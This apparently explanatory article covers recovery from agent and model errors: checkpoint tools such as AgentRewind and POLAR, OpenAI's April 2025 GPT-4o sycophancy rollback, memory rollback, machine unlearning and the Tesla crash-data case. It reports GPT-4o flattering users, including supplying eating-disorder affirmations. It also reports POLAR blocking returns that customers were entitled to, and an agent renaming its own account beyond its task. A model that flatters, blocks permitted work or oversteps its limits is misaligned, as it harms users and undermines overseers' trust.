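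An outbox is a table of messages waiting to go out. The system saves a change to an order and the request to charge the card in one database transaction, so the database can't hold one without the other. A separate program then sends each request and marks it as sent. If that program crashes after sending a request but before marking it, it will send the request again, so an outbox still needs idempotency keys. Restoring the whole database can also bring back old requests marked as unsent, so the effect log should be stored outside that database. An outbox can hold requests for a while before sending them, which creates an undo window like Railway's 48 hours for deleted volumes.

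Compensating actions need the same protection. According to the blog tianpan.co, a refund can time out and need a retry just as a charge can, and without a key the builder might get the money twice. A reviewer can easily test all of this before release with a bank's test account. The reviewer stops the process just after the charge, restores the checkpoint, lets the agent continue and counts the payments.

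### AgentRewind and what a restored agent should remember

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checkpoints the agent's context (the text it is working from) and the files in its workspace before each of the model's decisions. When the agent is stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the files and context and adds the note.

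One test of AgentRewind shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. The agent had to repair a software library and build a catalogue of image files, including six that were damaged on purpose. It ran the catalogue tool with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on could make new damaged files but could not restore the original contents. An agent that started over got the files back but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the tool, kept the repairs and completed the task.

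The researchers built a benchmark of 82 long engineering tasks, called MettleBench. On it, AgentRewind raised the success rate of OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. They then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
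| Restores both but keeps no note | 51.2% |

Restoring the agent's context without restoring its files was much worse than never rewinding. The restored context described files that had since changed, which is the same mismatch that caused the double payment.

The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that other researchers built, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. MettleBench suits AgentRewind because many of the benchmark's tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. Its checker also gives the agent the first unmet requirement after each failed submission. A company would rarely have such a reliable checker, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind depends on outside validation to recognise when an agent is stuck.

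AgentRewind reads the results of steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of running them again, so it doesn't repeat their external effects. But it can't undo a network request, and it offers little protection for steps taken after the checkpoint. If the agent charged a card in steps it later abandoned, only its own note might stop it from charging the card again. Rolling back an agent's long-term memory or a model's weights wouldn't reverse the payment either.

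*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a note should contain. Its method keeps general lessons from the abandoned attempt but drops claims about the current state. For example, an agent that found a key and then went back to an earlier point no longer has the key. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. It suits environments that the system can restore completely. Restoring the system doesn't reverse a payment, however, so the note has to record it.

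### POLAR, a recovery plan before approval

STRATUS and AgentRewind record what they need for recovery while the agent works. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derives the recovery sequence before the agent acts, so a reviewer can inspect it before approving the action.

POLAR relies on a table that a person writes in advance. For each tool that changes data, the table lists what would reverse the change, under what conditions and with what loss. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR looks up the reversing steps, checks their conditions against the current database and gives each step a score from 0 to 1:

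- An exact inverse scores the table author's confidence in the entry.
- An inverse that works only within some limit scores the same, or 0 if the current state is outside the limit.
- A compensating action scores the confidence multiplied by (1 − loss).
- An action that irreversibly uses something up, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, because an average could be high even if one step in ten were impossible to reverse. The tested version of POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80 or has no complete recovery sequence.

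For the plasterboard order, releasing the reservation might score 1. If the table's author has 0.95 confidence in the refund and puts the loss at 0.10, the charge scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855 and goes ahead. The confirmation email is an outside effect and scores 0, so POLAR would always block it. Reversibility is only one consideration in approving an action, and many useful actions are irreversible.

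The evaluation shows the same problem. Kang and colleagues tested six models on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and attempted 150 runs of each model in each setting. POLAR improved the average score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. On airline tasks, it raised the scores of four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the scores of the two strongest. On shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may be entitled to request.

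Even the airline gains may have little to do with recovery sequences. In a separate test, the researchers removed all reversals except exact inverses from the table. The airline table had none, so POLAR refused nearly every change, but the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full table. A weak agent that often makes wrong bookings may simply do better when it is blocked from booking.

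Kang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also never ran the recovery sequences to test them. Because their saved records conflicted, they withheld the results for a version that asks the user for confirmation. So nobody has shown that people make better approval decisions when they can see a recovery plan. A reviewer could still use the table in an architecture review by picking an entry and asking the team to demonstrate the reversal.

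### Do compensating actions exist, and do they work?

All these designs assume that somebody can supply a working undo. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption for agents that change their own prompts, tools and settings. For each of 600 tasks, a model wrote a change and a way to reverse it. The change was useful in 478 cases, but in 197 of those (about 41%) the reversal failed when the researchers tried it from a range of starting states.

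Often the recovery system lacked the operations it needed. With the original operations, a program with privileged information could build a working undo for only 48 of the 197 failures. After the researchers added operations for files, network connections and the order of processing steps, it could do so for 191. The experiments used simulated software, where engineers can add a missing operation, but the wholesaler can't add one to its bank's systems.

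A compensating action may still fail when needed. If each of four compensating actions works 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, all four work only about 81% of the time (0.95 to the fourth power). Even that figure may be optimistic, because the bank outage that interrupted an order may also block the refund.

Undoing an error also requires noticing it. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of them, an agent or a check flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. They estimate that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. These figures are rough because a language model classified the runs. One agent in their paper was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own account "Alex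 Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. It never changed the name back, though that would have been easy.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a 2026 mapping study, found that the evidence for rollback and related practices in agent applications came mainly from code repositories and testbeds. Only one study covered such applications in production, so a team can't assume that a published success rate will hold for its own bank and carrier.

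A reviewer can test what happens when compensation fails. For the plasterboard order, the reviewer would set the bank's test service to refuse the refund. The order should then show that the wholesaler owes the builder £480, and a named person should have a deadline for paying it. If the software only marks the order as cancelled, the builder has lost £480 and the wholesaler's records show nothing wrong.

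## The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025 and other learned or remembered state

STRATUS and sagas undo separate actions, such as a changed setting or a card payment. A model's training and an agent's memory are harder to undo because they build up from many small changes, and later changes depend on earlier ones. An operator who has kept copies can restore an earlier model or memory, but by then people may have acted on the system's output.

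In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT ran on, and withdrew it within days because the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a brief account that week, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller one on 2 May.

### How the update passed its tests

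When OpenAI updates a model in ChatGPT, it often tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weight of each signal therefore shapes how the model behaves.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes intended to make better use of memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably added to the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI gave no measurements for the separate changes, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

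Before the release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's prepared test questions and in an A/B test with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. But some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and no pre-release test measured it, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and its published principles discourage it.

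OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI judges models in these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just started using as a reward signal in training. A model that had learned to please users would therefore tend to do well. A reviewer could have noticed the overlap before release by listing the reward signals next to the test measures.

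### What the rollback restored

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the fault clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions (the system prompt) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

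OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because it still had the old version and could change the prompt separately from the model. A company that rents a model may not be able to go back, especially if the supplier has retired the old version.

The rollback gave users more balanced answers from then on, but it did not change the answers they had received over the previous five days. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. Somebody with a real eating disorder could have received the same reply. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the updated model as endorsing harmful ideas.

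OpenAI can't reverse what people did on the model's advice, and usually won't know what they did. Neither of its posts mentions trying to find or warn the users who received harmful answers. A notice in the affected conversations might have helped some of them.

A slower release would have left less to repair. OpenAI finished the release in about a day and took two more days to recognise the fault. If it had stopped at 5% of users until Monday, the other 95% would not have received the faulty update. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, 5% would still have been 25 million, probably enough for complaints to appear. Slower releases are only a partial safeguard, though, because a small trial can miss a fault that nobody is measuring, as the A/B test did.

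OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, to test for sycophancy, and to try some updates on volunteers first. It also reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user had sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Restoring the earlier model would not by itself have removed memories that ChatGPT saved during those five days, and OpenAI's posts don't cover what happened to them.

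### How one false memory leads to many decisions

Suppose a supplier emails the wholesaler that the minimum order for cement is 400 bags. The minimum applies only to a promotion in March, but the purchasing assistant saves it in its memory as a general rule. Over the next two months the warehouse needs 120 bags on five occasions, and the assistant buys 400 each time, for a total of 2,000 bags instead of 600. The assistant has also condensed its notes into a summary, "we buy cement in bulk", and saved an ordering routine that rounds cement orders up to 400.

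A clerk then finds the false record and deletes it. The five orders still stand, and each needs a compensating action, if the supplier will take the bags back. The summary and the routine also remain, so the next order may be for 400 bags too. Even if the clerk finds and deletes both, the model could draw the same conclusion again from the order history, which shows five purchases of 400.

*Always-On Agents*, the survey of agents with lasting memory, lists other places where a deleted fact can survive, including logs, cached prompts, memories shared with other agents, and embeddings (the lists of numbers a system uses to search its memory by meaning). Some systems only lower a record's priority over time, so the right query can still bring it back. Adding a correction doesn't fully solve the problem either. In one study the survey describes, agents usually violated a user's earlier correction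 even when they had recalled it.

The operator may not know what the memory contains. The survey cites an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had created without the user asking. Restoring an older copy of the whole memory would remove a false entry, but also everything true the agent had learned since.

A more selective repair needs links that the system makes as it goes along. The survey's term is rollback traceability, which means that every action keeps a link to the records behind it. For the cement, the stored links might look like this:

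```
memory 17    "minimum cement order: 400 bags"
source       supplier's email, 3 March
saved by     assistant, without a clerk's approval
led to       summary 4, ordering routine 2
used in      orders 5102, 5117, 5131, 5140, 5166
```

With these links, the clerk can go from the false record to everything that needs attention, so nobody has to check two months of orders. But like any trace, the links don't prove that the record caused the orders. They are also easily lost when an agent condenses many records into one summary without noting which ones it used. A log that nobody can alter is good for tracing but conflicts with a customer's request for deletion, and the survey found this conflict unresolved.

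### How rare rollback is in research on agents

The survey's team started with 97 works and expanded the set to 435 in fifteen rounds of searching, up to June 2026. Most rounds targeted neglected subjects such as rollback and deletion. The team labelled each work by category, subject, the properties of stored state it addressed, and which of ten stages it covered, from observing and writing to forgetting and rollback. A work could have several labels.

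| Stage | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 | 62% |
| Writing it | 200 | 46% |
| Forgetting it | 66 | 15% |
| Rollback | 27 | 6% |

None of the works from before 2025 had any form of rollback, while 9.5% of those from 2026 did. The team found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after stored state had become corrupted, or what it cost. The wholesaler therefore couldn't base a recovery time objective for its assistant's memory on any of these works and would have to measure recovery itself.

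The figure of 27 is approximate. A second person labelled 236 of the works without seeing the original labels, and the two labellers agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked for rollback. The count also combines rollback of internal state with the much rarer rollback of external effects. Still, labelling errors could hardly explain the difference between 27 and 269. Because the team searched for rollback, rollback's share of the wider literature may be even lower, unless much of the relevant work uses terms that the searches missed.

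The EvoUndo experiment, which came out after the survey's cut-off, measured recovery, though only in simulation. In one example from Sah and colleagues, an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. To undo this, the system needs the old value and a record of whether the setting existed before the change, because if it didn't, the correct undo is to delete it. The 197 failed reversals came from tasks involving tools, the order of processing steps and other more complicated state. None came from the 100 tasks about configuration, which covered simple settings like this one.

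### Why training data is hard to remove

Suppose the wholesaler trains a model on past orders to predict whether a customer will reorder within a month. A builder then asks the wholesaler to delete his data. The wholesaler can easily remove his orders from the database, but the model has already learned from them.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why there is no simple way to remove training examples from a model. Nobody has a practical way to measure how one example affected the weights of a complex model. Training also takes examples in random order, and each step starts from the weights the previous steps produced, so an early example affects everything after it. Under the paper's strict standard, removal must produce the same range of models, with the same probabilities, as training that never included the example. Retraining from scratch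 meets this standard but can be very expensive.

Their cheaper method limits in advance how far an example's influence can spread. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. With a million past orders, it could work as follows:

1. The wholesaler divides the orders into ten equal shards of 100,000, with each order in only one shard.
2. It trains ten separate models, one on each shard, which share nothing during training.
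3. It divides each shard into ten slices. It trains the shard's model on slice 1 and saves the weights, then on slices 1 and 2 and saves them again, and so on.
4. For each prediction, all ten models vote.

To remove one order, the wholesaler retrains only the model whose shard contained it, using the shard's other 99,999 orders. The other nine models were not trained on that order, so removing it takes about a tenth of the work of retraining the whole ensemble.

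The saved weights can reduce this further, because retraining can start from the last copy made before the order's slice was added. If each step takes one unit of compute per slice it uses, the ten steps take 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 units. For an order in slice 10, only the last step has to be repeated, which takes 10 units.

| Slice with the order | Work repeated for its model | Share of the ensemble's training |
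|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 of 55 units | 10% |
| 5 | 45 of 55 | 8.2% |
| 10 | 10 of 55 | 1.8% |
| Average over all slices | 38.5 of 55 | 7% |

The wholesaler has to store up to 100 sets of weights to get this saving. The saving also shrinks as requests accumulate. If the wholesaler handles ten requests together, each concerning an order in a random shard, it can expect to retrain 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of the models. With thirty requests, this rises to 96%. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding saved time only when the number of requests was less than three times the number of shards.

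If one builder's 200 orders were scattered at random, they would almost certainly affect all ten models. The wholesaler should therefore decide before training to keep each customer's orders in one shard.

SISA can also reduce accuracy, since each model learns from only a fraction of the data. The researchers tested it with 20 shards and 50 slices:

| Data | Removal requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
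|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| Photographs of house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 categories | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

In the ImageNet figure, an answer counts as correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the loss in accuracy to about two points, but SISA can't remove anything the model learned from that data.

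*Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts the method to remove a whole category from an image classifier. Training and running many separate copies of a large language model would rarely be practical.

### Approximate unlearning in 2025 and 2026

*Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) classifies SISA and full retraining as exact unlearning, not approximate. For language models, approximate methods often adjust the trained model so that it performs badly on the unwanted material and normally on everything else. This takes much less compute than retraining, but the model may still contain facts that it no longer outputs.

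Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested five approximate unlearning methods. They invented 400 people, trained a model to memorise details such as their postcodes, and then used each method to remove some of those details. After one method, the model typically answered questions about the removed postcodes with nonsense. But the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by always choosing the letter or digit that the model scored as least likely to come next. This worked because the unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking. An ordinary user couldn't normally do this because it requires the model's internal scores, but an auditor or anyone with a copy of the model could.

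Compression is a more ordinary risk. Companies often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits, to make it cheaper to run. By 2025 researchers had shown that quantization could bring back knowledge a model had supposedly unlearned. Khan and Sohel (2026) found in *DurableUn* that models could pass a forgetting test at 16 bits and still reproduce the content at 4 bits. None of the seven methods they evaluated combined strong forgetting, good performance on other material and resistance to 4-bit compression. But Hu and colleagues found that compression recovered little of the private information they tested, so a model can pass one test and fail the other.

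Newer unlearning methods withstand compression better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method still works after 4-bit compression. Its results support this on a test with books, where the score for remaining knowledge (lower is better) fell, but on news articles the score rose from about 19 to 29. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes the problem to forgetting that depends on very precise weight values, which rounding disturbs. Its method chooses weights and compression together, and the paper also reports more durable forgetting.

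Anyone relying on approximate unlearning should therefore test the compressed model that users will receive. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) adds two checks. The first briefly retrains the model on related material and compares how fast the removed knowledge returns with how fast a reference model learns it. The second looks for traces of the knowledge in the model's internal activity. Passing all of these tests would still not prove that the information is gone.

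It is usually safer not to train a model on facts that may need to be deleted. The wholesaler can instead keep customers' details in a database that the model queries when needed. The wholesaler can then delete a row, though it still has to deal with copies in logs and memory.

### What to ask about each kind of state

OpenAI could return to an earlier model, but doing so didn't help it find the people who had received advice from the faulty one. A reviewer should therefore ask separately whether the operator can restore each kind of state and whether it can trace later decisions to a bad version or record.

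| State | What restoring it requires | What tracing its effects requires |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A stored old version, or a supplier's commitment to keep it available | The exact model version in every decision record |
| Prompt | A numbered version for every edit, separate from the model's | The prompt version in every decision record |
| Settings that the agent can change | The old value, saved before the change | The settings in force at each decision |
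| Memory | Dated copies, and a way to remove one record with everything derived from it | A list of the memories that the model read before each decision |
| Training data | Shards with saved weights, or a budget for full retraining | A list of the data behind each model version |

The reviewer can test the memory row before release. In a test copy of the purchasing system, the reviewer plants the false cement minimum and runs several weeks of simulated orders. A team member, given only the false record's number, then has to find every order, summary and routine it influenced. After the clean-up, the reviewer asks for 120 bags again. If the assistant still orders 400, something derived from the record has survived.

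The team should also practise restoring an old copy of the memory, because the copy may contain details that a customer has since asked the wholesaler to delete. The wholesaler needs to keep a list of deletions outside the memory and reapply it after every restore.

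## Benavides v. Tesla: a crash record that existed but was not produced

Investigators can use a record only if they can get it. In the lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash in Key Largo, Florida, the plaintiffs spent more than a year asking for a record that Tesla told them it didn't have. Tesla had received the record on the night of the crash, and a deleted copy was still readable in the car's computer.

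### The crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road. He had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out what both sides agreed happened next. Autopilot's limit on that road was 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone, bent down for it and drove through the junction into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

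The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alert about any of them and did not brake. McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking and would otherwise have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. Whether Tesla's design had contributed was harder to establish, so Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister Neima, who sued on behalf of the estate, wanted to know what the car's software had perceived and done.

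### One snapshot, two copies

After a crash, a Tesla's computer gathers its data into a package called a snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes the usual route from there:

1. The car compresses the snapshot and sends it to Tesla over the air.
2. Tesla's system lists it in an index under the ID of the car's Autopilot computer.
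3. The system unpacks the files and distributes them across Tesla's servers, where it indexes them again under an ID for the trip.
4. Tesla's staff can then use the files to make an "augmented video", which shows what the car's systems were detecting and commanding.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla’s Data Hoard*, the airbags trigger the snapshot, and the car deletes its copy once the upload succeeds. In *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report based on court records, Thadani and Siddiqui found that McGee's car uploaded the snapshot, received an automatic acknowledgement from Tesla and, moments later, "unlinked" the local copy. Unlinking normally removes a file's name from the storage directory but leaves its contents in place until the computer reuses the space.

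### A failed search and a recovery

The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found footage from the forward-facing camera and a diagnostic log, but neither of the two IDs led to a snapshot, so Tesla concluded that the car had never sent one. The search didn't support such a strong conclusion, because the index entries would also be missing if the snapshot had arrived and somebody had later moved or deleted it.

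The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers. About two months after the crash, one of its investigators, Corporal David Riso, had taken two of them to a Tesla service centre for a meeting one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. A technician copied data from the media unit, which runs the touchscreen, and told Riso the data was corrupted. The snapshot was in the other computer, the Autopilot unit. The technician attested that he had never powered that unit on, but Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence against it and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data at the time of the inspection.

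The plaintiffs obtained both computers in August 2024. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla proposed powering on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. A self-described hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, strongly objected. Starting the unit launches automatic processes, possibly including software updates, that could have overwritten the deleted snapshot. He worked instead from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate that leaves the original storage untouched. Within minutes he found the data the car had marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Over the next few days he made an augmented video from it.

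The plaintiffs were lucky that the computer's contents had survived for more than five years. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, advises anyone who has a serious Tesla crash to make sure that nobody touches the computer. This is sensible advice, but few people would think of it right after a crash.

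### Did Tesla hide the record?

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately deleting its own copy, steering the police away from the snapshot, and later trying to destroy the copy in the car. They asked Judge Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the alleged defect as proven. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) makes a similar accusation based on the trial transcripts.

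Tesla replied that it had searched diligently and made an honest mistake. Its attorney, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and told jurors that it would "never think about hiding" the data, because the data showed that McGee had time to react.

In April 2025 Judge Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She called its failure to find the data negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. She also found that the delay had not significantly damaged their case, since they now had everything they had asked for and the trial was three months away. But they had the data because their own experts had recovered it. If the car had reused the storage space, Tesla might never have corrected its answer.

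It is still unclear what happened to Tesla's copy. According to the sanctions order, the snapshot was on Tesla's servers all along, and Tesla admitted this. Yet a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial* (Bolado, 2025) reports testimony from a Tesla engineer who could not explain how the data had been deleted or moved. According to a summary by Singleton, a law firm on the plaintiffs' side, the manager thought the deletion was probably an accident. The order and the manager's testimony could both be right if somebody removed the package or its index entries while the unpacked files survived elsewhere, but that is a guess.

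| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Tesla received the snapshot on the night of the crash | Established, and Tesla admits it had the data |
| The car marked its own copy for deletion after the upload | Supported by court records and testimony |
| Somebody at Tesla deleted or moved the central copy | Probable according to Tesla's own witness, cause unknown |
| Tesla hid the data on purpose | Alleged by the plaintiffs; the judge found insufficient evidence |
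| Tesla was negligent in failing to find the data | Found by the judge |
| Tesla shares the blame for the crash | Found by the jury, under appeal |

### The trial and the verdict

Once both sides had the record, they disagreed about what it showed. In the augmented video, the car detects a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds away at 62 mph. Smith told the jury that a driver watching the road would have had plenty of time. The plaintiffs' lead attorney, Brett Schreiber, argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending, which could be true even if Smith was right.

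In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. It said he had overridden the cruise control with his foot, had not read the manual, and had ignored one audible and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash. Those warnings concerned his hands, his attention and the cruise control, which would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator, and none concerned the Tahoe.

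The plaintiffs could also point to the 23 "strikeouts" McGee had collected for inattentive driving on Autopilot in three months of ownership. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

The snapshot was a good trace, but it left some of the car's behaviour unexplained. Autopilot aborted about 1.65 seconds before the impact, and the data didn't show why. Before the trial, the parties still disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brakes.

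In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, as Marquette University Law School reports. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* puts Tesla's share of the damages to Benavides Leon's estate at $19.5 million and the punitive damages at $200 million, which brings the total to about $243 million. McGee had settled separately. Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' pretrial offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

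Nobody can say how much of the $200 million was due to the missing record. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings told the press she thought the jury was punishing a cover-up. Tesla quotes her in its motion and complains that Judge Bloom let the plaintiffs argue in closing that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt", even after ruling it irrelevant to punitive damages.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups support Tesla, warning that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough to find that defects led to the crash and that McGee had been misled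 about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in autumn 2026, and Tesla maintained that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### The design choices behind the dispute

The car first saved the snapshot to its own storage, which was a good choice because a car may crash where there is no mobile signal. But the rule for deleting the snapshot was flawed. An airbag deployment triggered the snapshot, which triggered an upload, which triggered deletion of the local copy, so a serious crash led to the deletion when it should have prevented it.

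The rule frees up storage, which matters because the car has only 32 gigabytes onboard, according to IEEE Spectrum, and may take snapshots for many routine purposes. But airbags rarely deploy, so Tesla could have exempted crash snapshots from automatic deletion and kept them until somebody outside the company had a copy, without using much storage. The unlinked file in McGee's car had an undo window of more than five years, but only by accident, and its length wasn't known in advance as Railway's 48 hours was.

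The central copy also needed protection. Companies often use a legal hold, an instruction that suspends deletion of records likely to matter in a dispute. This works best when software applies it automatically, because staff may not hear about a lawsuit for years. Here the estate sued two years after the crash and asked for the data two years after that. Requiring a company to keep its logs for a minimum period would not have been enough either, since Tesla had the files and still failed to find them.

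Access was just as important. Tesla was the defendant and kept the evidence, and it was the only party that could routinely search the data because outsiders could not easily read the format. Even an honest company in that position will have trouble persuading others that its search was thorough. Giving the car's owner or the police a readable copy soon after the crash would have avoided most of the dispute. Greentheonly claims that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not repeat the recovery on a car that crashed today, which would make an outside check harder now.

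Tesla could also have made the search less fragile by keeping a separate list of the acknowledgements its system sent to cars. Because the system had sent this car one, the list would have shown that the snapshot had arrived, even if both index entries were gone.

### What a tamper-evident log can and cannot prove

A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect later changes. It relies on a hash, a short code that a program computes from some data. Changing the data changes the hash, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way to construct different data with the same one. In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash. This invented example shortens the hashes to four characters:

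```
entry 1  car created snapshot 88
         hash of (entry 1)          = 7c1e

entry 2  maker received snapshot 88
         hash of (entry 2 + 7c1e)   = b03a

entry 3  car marked its copy for deletion
         hash of (entry 3 + b03a)   = 59d4
```

Suppose somebody later changes entry 2 to "upload failed". Its hash is now e812 instead of the stored b03a, so anyone who recomputes it will notice the mismatch. If the forger replaces b03a with e812, the hash of entry 3 no longer comes out as 59d4, so the forger has to recompute that as well. This is quick for someone who controls the whole log, so somebody else has to keep a copy of the final hash. If a police officer wrote down 59d4 on the night of the crash, the forged log would end in a different hash and the officer could prove that somebody had changed it.

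The chain cannot prove that the log is complete. If the software never wrote entry 2, perhaps because no engineer had thought to log receipts, the other two entries would still form a valid chain. A valid chain also doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. The published copy of the sanctions order has a similar limit. At the end of it, the US Government Publishing Office attests that the document is unaltered since the office released it, but that doesn't cover anything that happened before the release.

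In Tesla's case, a chain with outside witnesses might have shown when the central copy disappeared and who was responsible, if the system logged deletions. It would not have helped anyone find the surviving files.

Checking for missing entries requires a second record that someone else keeps. In the Key Largo case, data in the car's own storage showed that Tesla's answer was wrong. The wholesaler could compare its purchasing assistant's log with the bank's list of payments to find any that were not logged. A reviewer can test this before release by making ten payments in the bank's test service, with logging switched off for one, and checking whether the comparison finds it.

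## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: what the law asks of an explanation

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, whom the courts call CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her unlikely to pay. When she asked about the decision, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), the company behind the assessment, gave her information that contradicted it by showing her credit to be very good.

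Her complaint led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025). The case concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. It entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and, in most cases where it allows such decisions, to contest the result.

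### How a €10 contract reached the EU's highest court

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), an advisory opinion written before the judgment, cites an earlier ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under that ruling, producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. D&B could therefore have made such a decision even though it was the phone operator that refused the contract. This means that a component that only passes on a number can carry the duty to explain.

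The dispute went through four Austrian bodies:

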